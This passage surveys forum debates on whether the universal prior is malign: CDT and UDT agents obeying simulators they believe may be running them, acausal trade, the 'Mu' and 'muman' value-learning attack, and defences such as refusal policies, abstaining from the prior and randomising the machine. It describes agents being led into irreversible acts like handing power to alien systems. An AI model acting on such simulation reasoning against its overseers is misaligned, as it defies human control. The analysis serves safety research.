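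The reader called this a misconception. CDT agents don't try to influence anyone acausally, but others can still influence them. Suppose a CDT agent can accurately simulate alien civilisations and discovers that the typical one has provably promised to run trillions of copies of it and richly reward every copy that does what the civilisation wants. The agent works out that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in such simulations. Obeying will then probably cause it to receive the reward, so CDT recommends obeying.

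Suppose an agent values the reward at r and would lose L by obeying outside a simulation. If it assigns probability 0.999 to being a simulated copy, it should obey when 0.999r is more than 0.001L, which means when L is less than 999r. The original agent, outside the simulation, then loses L and gets nothing. If the agent's prior overrates the simulators by 10 bits, the true odds of being a copy are about even, and it should not have risked much more than r.

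### Three recipients

Wyeth replied that believing one may be in a simulation is not the same as making an acausal trade. He thought the reader's wording exaggerated the danger. The reader maintained that it was a kind of acausal trade, probably the simplest kind, and the only one possible with a CDT agent. Simulators can change such an agent's incentives only by putting it in a closed loop, where its behaviour causes what happens to it next.

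Acausal trade requires that both parties gain, that each predicts the other, and that each acts because the other's action depends on its own. Whether simulators and their target meet these conditions depends on what kind of system the target is.

| Recipient | Do the simulators offer it anything? | Must they deliver? | Does its policy affect their choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure predictor | No | They only have to print the bit they want it to forecast | It has a fixed rule and chooses nothing |
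| CDT agent | A reward inside the simulation | Only if its beliefs depend on whether they would | Yes, but it ignores this |
| UDT agent | Something it values in their universe | Only if its beliefs depend on whether they would | Yes, and it chooses its policy accordingly |

A pure predictor, such as the Solomonoff predictor, has no use for a reward. It conditions on its data regardless of what the simulators do, so it can't accept or refuse an offer. Its users can decide whether to rely on it, but the simulators don't offer them anything. The reader's description of a Solomonoff agent "rationally" taking a deal only fits an agent that uses the prior to pursue goals.

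The CDT agent wants the reward the simulators promise, but it is less clear that they have to deliver it. Once a copy has obeyed, rewarding it gains them nothing more. They have a reason to keep their promise only if the original's belief that they will keep it depends on whether they really would. In the reader's example it does, because the agent can check the proof of their promise. A weaker agent might conclude from general considerations that simulators usually keep their promises. Any particular civilisation could then switch off its copies as soon as they had obeyed, or never run them, and the original would behave the same way.

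The simulators would not simulate a CDT agent that they expected to refuse, so its policy affects what they do. But the agent ignores this when it reasons. It takes the number of simulations as given and considers only what its act will cause from wherever it is, as it would if an employer offered it wages. The reward also goes to the copies rather than to the original, which bears the loss. If the original cares about its copies as much as about itself, and the simulators deliver the reward, both sides may benefit. If it cares only about its own future, it has lost a bet about where it is, either through bad luck or because its prior gave the wrong odds.

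A UDT agent could accept the simulators' offer even if it knew that nobody was simulating it. It compares policies across every universe it gives weight to, and a policy of accepting leads the simulators to produce something it values in their universe. The simulators act because of the agent's policy, which it adopts because of how they will act. If each predicts the other well, this meets all the conditions of acausal trade, even if the agent's terms are terrible by the standards of a better prior. The simulators have to deliver for the same reason that Bo had to give when Ann could foresee his choice.

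Wyeth was right that a CDT agent which obeys is not trading, and the reader offered to give up the word "trade" if it was causing the disagreement. Whichever word is used, the reader was right that being unwilling to trade acausally does not protect an agent, because it can respond to a simulation incentive without any idea that its policy is why the simulators got involved. Both could accept that a CDT agent obeys once it is 99.9 per cent sure that it is a copy and will get a large reward. They disagreed about how easily an agent would come to believe this and how long the belief would last.

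### Correction after the act

The reader first argued that observation could never correct the belief, because a good simulation looks exactly like the real world. Wyeth answered that the agent learns as soon as the two possibilities lead to different predictions, for instance when a promised reward doesn't arrive.

If a promised reward doesn't arrive, that is strong evidence that the agent is not in a simulation. If the odds are 999 to 1 that the agent is in a simulation, and simulators fail to deliver a promised reward on time in 1 per cent of cases, one missed reward reduces the odds to about 10 to 1, and a second reduces them to about 1 to 10. Simulators who ask for a long series of small favours will therefore soon lose their influence over the original, unsimulated agent.

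Wyeth noted that threats may stay credible for longer than promises. An agent can learn from it when a promised reward fails to arrive, but if it obeys a threat, it never finds out whether the simulators would have carried it out.

The reader replied that an agent may learn too late that a promise was broken. Simulators can ask for a single irreversible act, such as building a copy of their own agent or handing over all power to it, and promise the reward afterward. When the original has to decide, both possibilities fit everything it has seen, so the odds are still 999 to 1. This seems to refute the claim that experience will protect a CDT agent. But it doesn't show that an agent would ever reach such odds, which Wyeth doubted because of the obstacles listed in his post.

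He also pointed out that anyone who thinks many priors overrate simulations must have a prior that doesn't, so the mistake should be avoidable. This argument may help a designer who has noticed the mistake and can choose a different prior, but an agent that already has the faulty prior sees nothing wrong with it.

The reader eventually conceded that the danger was unlikely to arise in practice, but for reasons other than Wyeth's obstacles. The reader expected the first superintelligent systems to reason much as people do, with rules of thumb and common sense rather than a fixed prior and a fixed set of goals. They would formalise their reasoning only after thinking through puzzles like this one far more thoroughly than humans have. This is a forecast. Kosoy had doubted that common sense would hold out against a detailed and well-supported theory of what simulators want, and the reader offered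 no argument that it would.

### Rent that never ends

Wyeth limited his point about experience to CDT. It doesn't apply to UDT, because an updateless agent doesn't revise its policy when it learns which world it is in.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a forum post by a writer broadly sympathetic to UDT, illustrates this with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever. If it lands heads, Omega predicts what the agent would have done after tails and pays it $10,000 for each week it would have handed over the $100. When the coin lands tails, a UDT agent pays in the first week, and nothing it learns later changes its calculation, so by the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the benefit of a world that never existed.

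The post's other example is closer to a simulation incentive. Suppose an agent's prior gave it an even chance of being on Earth or in Lizard World, where the lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega makes it an offer that UDT would normally accept. If the lizards' reward is big enough, the agent refuses in order to please them, even though it now knows it will never meet them. A prior broad enough to learn from includes an enormous number of such worlds, and the post predicts that a UDT agent with such a prior would obey arbitrary commands from some of them.

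A commenter asked whether this problem was specific to UDT, since an agent that updates could also start out nearly certain that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and could avoid apples all its life. The post's writer agreed that this was a problem, but thought it was worse for a UDT agent, which faces both the god and the lizards. As with the irreversible act in Wyeth's thread, the agent can't test the god's promise until it is too late to choose differently.

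In July 2025, a forum writer concluded that a UDT agent with a universal prior is malign in about the same sense as the prior itself. The agent never stops giving up resources for the sake of universes that its designers know are not their own, because the influence of its prior never fades. The writer considered this a failure even if the agent had resources to spare, and recommended building agents that keep updating at least until they know more than we do. The writer also advised people who want to follow UDT themselves to start from something like their present beliefs and give up nothing for imaginary worlds they have already ruled out.

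*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* proposes a compromise called eventual learning. The agent always applies UDT to the beliefs it held at an earlier time, and that time moves forward as the agent does. An agent that uses its beliefs from a year earlier, for example, pays Omega for 52 weeks, a total of $5,200, and then stops because those beliefs now include the result of the toss. Such an agent can still make some deals with worlds that might have been, but it can't keep paying forever because of any one of them.

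The post also considers treating the agent's policy as a bargain among its own hypotheses. A hypothesis like Lizard World that demands control over behaviour in many other worlds might then count as greedy and get little. The post leaves this as an open problem. A solution would have to settle what counts as a fair share, which was already difficult in Oesterheld's example of three cake owners.

### Mu and the muman

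In an older thread on Christiano's argument, a commenter imagined an alien superintelligence called Mu that has strong reasons to simulate an AI. Under UDT, the AI should simply act as if it were outside Mu's simulation, even if most of its copies are inside, because the copies outside have far more influence on the universe. The commenter thought the AI didn't need all of UDT to reach this conclusion, since it is enough that less is at stake in the simulation. Matolcsi's remedy in 2024 was the same.

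But an agent can weigh what is at stake only if it knows what it values. Suppose the AI is still learning its values by inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. Mu can then lead it to suspect that she is a "muman", who has Mu's values and pretends to be human to take over the learning process. By human values, almost everything depends on the case in which the AI is outside the simulation, but Mu can arrange for a great deal to depend, by its own values, on the case in which the AI is inside it. The AI has no neutral way to compare the two cases, because it would need the values it is still trying to learn.

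Another participant didn't see how this could harm an AI in the real world. Mu can tamper only with the AIs that it simulates. Those AIs will learn the wrong values, but a real-world AI will watch a real person and learn the right ones if it discounts simulation hypotheses or deliberately avoids thinking about Mu. "Mu can't acausally influence you unless you deliberately open a channel to it," the participant wrote.

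The answer was that it is very hard to specify which hypotheses the AI should discount. The participant had overlooked that someone would have to define the filter formally, and accepted the answer at once.

It is hard to write a rule that excludes simulators from the universal prior, because the programs in it aren't labeled. A rule against programs in which an agent chooses the output would exclude the accurate account of the sealed room, since the woman inside chooses every bit she produces. Excluding programs in which a computer generates the observations would rule out ordinary data from digital cameras. A narrower rule could exclude only computers in universes with different laws from ours, but it assumes we know our own laws, and it would fail to exclude simulators in our own future.

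The word "deliberately" is also doubtful. A system that uses something like the universal prior has the channel open from the start, without ever deciding to open it. Someone else in the thread thought that every credible proposal for working out what an AI should value involved such a prior. A system that instead reasons its way to the existence of simulators could in principle avoid thinking about them. But if thinking about them improved its forecasts, its designers would have to keep it from a line of thought that it had good reason to follow.

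### Never giving in

In 2025, another of Wyeth's readers tried instead to remove the simulators' motive. Simulators run copies of an agent because they expect to influence it. If the agent would behave the same way whether or not they ran copies, they gain nothing by running them, so they don't. The agent can then be confident that it isn't in a simulation of this kind.

This reader, who thought malign priors were more a problem of decision theory than of belief, also sketched a formal version. Let A be the agent and M a possible simulator that has different goals and lives in a simpler world. M is malign with respect to A if, given everything A has observed, A is more likely to be in M's simulation than in the real world. M will simulate A's observations only if it expects influence in return. So when A considers what would happen if it ignored M, the probability that M is simulating it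 falls to zero. The reader compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent who is going to take only one box thinks it very unlikely that the predictor foresaw her taking both.

The argument for refusing is stronger against threats than against promises. Suppose the original loses 50 units by obeying. An agent that gives in to threats loses those 50 units. If simulators know an agent will refuse, it loses nothing, because nobody benefits from creating copies of it to punish. Suppose instead that the simulators promise 1 unit to each of 999 copies if the agent obeys. By refusing, the original keeps its 50 units, but the copies miss out on 999. An agent that counts the copies' rewards as its own gain, and has good reason to trust its prior, should accept.

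Refusal also deters only simulators who can recognise a refuser in advance. If simulators who can't do this gain 1,000 units from every original that obeys and use 1 on each attempt, they will continue as long as more than one target in a thousand obeys. An agent with a firm policy of refusing may then find itself in a simulation anyway, because the simulators couldn't tell it apart from agents that obey.

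The main reply was that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can use any decision theory to choose an action, and that the prior supplies this model. An agent that holds hypotheses with manipulators in them sees them as descriptions of the world, not as hostile. The critic asked the reader to imagine an agent going about its daily life when its world model suddenly predicts that most of its available actions will lose it ten billion units. The agent can't dismiss the prediction on the grounds that its beliefs are adversarial, because that belief would also have to come from the same model.

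The reader answered that this was no different from the usual puzzles, in which the agent must also have learned somehow that it faces a reliable predictor. That is true, but in those puzzles the agent knows why the money is in the box. An agent can apply a policy of refusing simulators only when it can see that a simulator is behind a prediction. It can see this if it can inspect its hypotheses and finds one in which somebody is running copies of it to gain influence. If its world model is a black box that outputs only the predicted result of each action, the agent can't distinguish a simulator's threat from a prediction of ordinary danger, such as falling off a cliff.

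Refusing may be hard even when the simulators are plainly visible. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, someone put a harder case to the commenter who would never stab a member of his family. The reply asked him to imagine being highly confident that he was in a simulation whose makers would send his whole family to hell if he didn't stab them. If he did, the makers would bring them back to life and send everyone to heaven. Surgeons already cut people open for their own good, and some people have done terrible things because they believed a god would reward or punish them.

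An agent that judges each act by its current beliefs will obey in this case. To refuse, it has to stick to a policy that made sense before it formed those beliefs, as an updateless agent does. But an updateless agent also keeps paying Omega every week. Eventual learning ends the payments by having the agent act on more and more of what it has learned, but it may have "learned" that it is almost certainly a copy. Nobody in these threads described an agent that both ignores the threat of hell and stops paying the lizards, except by giving it a better prior.

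The commenter with the family preferred a system that detects when its motives conflict and doesn't act on any plan that seems good in one respect and awful in another. It would keep looking for a plan that seems good in every way, or stop and let a human supervisor tell it what its goals are supposed to be. This doesn't require a definition of a simulation hypothesis, but ordinary motives, such as helping the person in front of the system, must stay strong enough to produce a conflict. The idea is close to the confidence thresholds from the same discussion, and it fails in the same way if the simulators' hypothesis crowds out all the others.

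### If nobody uses the prior

Users can also protect themselves by not relying on the prior at all. Xu suggested that users everywhere might do this. How humans reason is evidence about how others reason, so if we decide that the prior is too dangerous to use for decisions, civilisations in other universes may well decide the same. Then no decisions would depend on the prior, and nobody would have a reason to spend resources on influencing it.

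Anyone who avoids using the prior is safe from it, whatever others do. The correlation with other civilisations matters only because it affects the manipulators' motives, and those that keep using the prior could still give them a reason to manipulate it. Xu mentioned civilisations that don't realise the prior is malign, or can't coordinate on avoiding it. He also imagined one with so much computing power that it could start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody discovered it.

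Careful civilisations protect themselves by not using the prior, but this puts the careless ones that still use it in more danger. If only one civilisation in a thousand still relies on the prior, manipulators who can work out which ones do will all target those. Each remaining user then faces manipulators with about 10 bits more weight than if every civilisation used the prior, because the manipulators are concentrating on a thousandth as many targets.

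Declining to base a decision on Solomonoff's prior may also not be enough to abstain. A civilisation must still base the decision on some beliefs, and both Kosoy and the reader who began the exchange with Wyeth thought that many other priors have the same weakness.

### A machine that nobody can guess

Xu's other defence, using precise historical data to choose the universal machine, would deprive manipulators of 20 to 30 bits of the anthropic update but leave them the 10 or so bits they gain by aiming at important decisions. If they had been 15 bits ahead of the intended program, losing 20 would put them 5 bits behind, with about 3 per cent of the weight in the forecast.

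Manipulators who have already computed Earth's history to predict a sensor here may find in that history the data used to select the machine. The users would do best to choose data that leave no trace in anything the predictor sees and that depend on very fine details of the past.

Manipulators who can't get the data could still pool their efforts, as Xu noted. Suppose there are a million civilisations, each of which has a short program on a different one of a million possible machines. Each would gain 1,000 units from influencing the decision and use 1 unit in the attempt. A civilisation would make the attempt if it knew the users had picked its machine. Without that knowledge, its chance is one in a million and its expected gain is only 0.001 units, so it doesn't try.

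If all of them made the attempt on behalf of a compromise goal worth 500 units to each, whichever one the machine happened to favour would succeed for everybody, and each would gain a net 499 units. But a member's own attempt adds only 0.0005 units to its expected benefit, so it would rather leave the attempt to the others. It has a reason to join only if its joining makes the others more likely to join. An increase of one percentage point in the share who take part would be worth 5 units to it, and it would break even at an increase of 0.2 percentage points. Randomising the machine therefore puts these manipulators in Ann's position, because each could previously act alone but now needs strangers in other universes to cooperate because it does.
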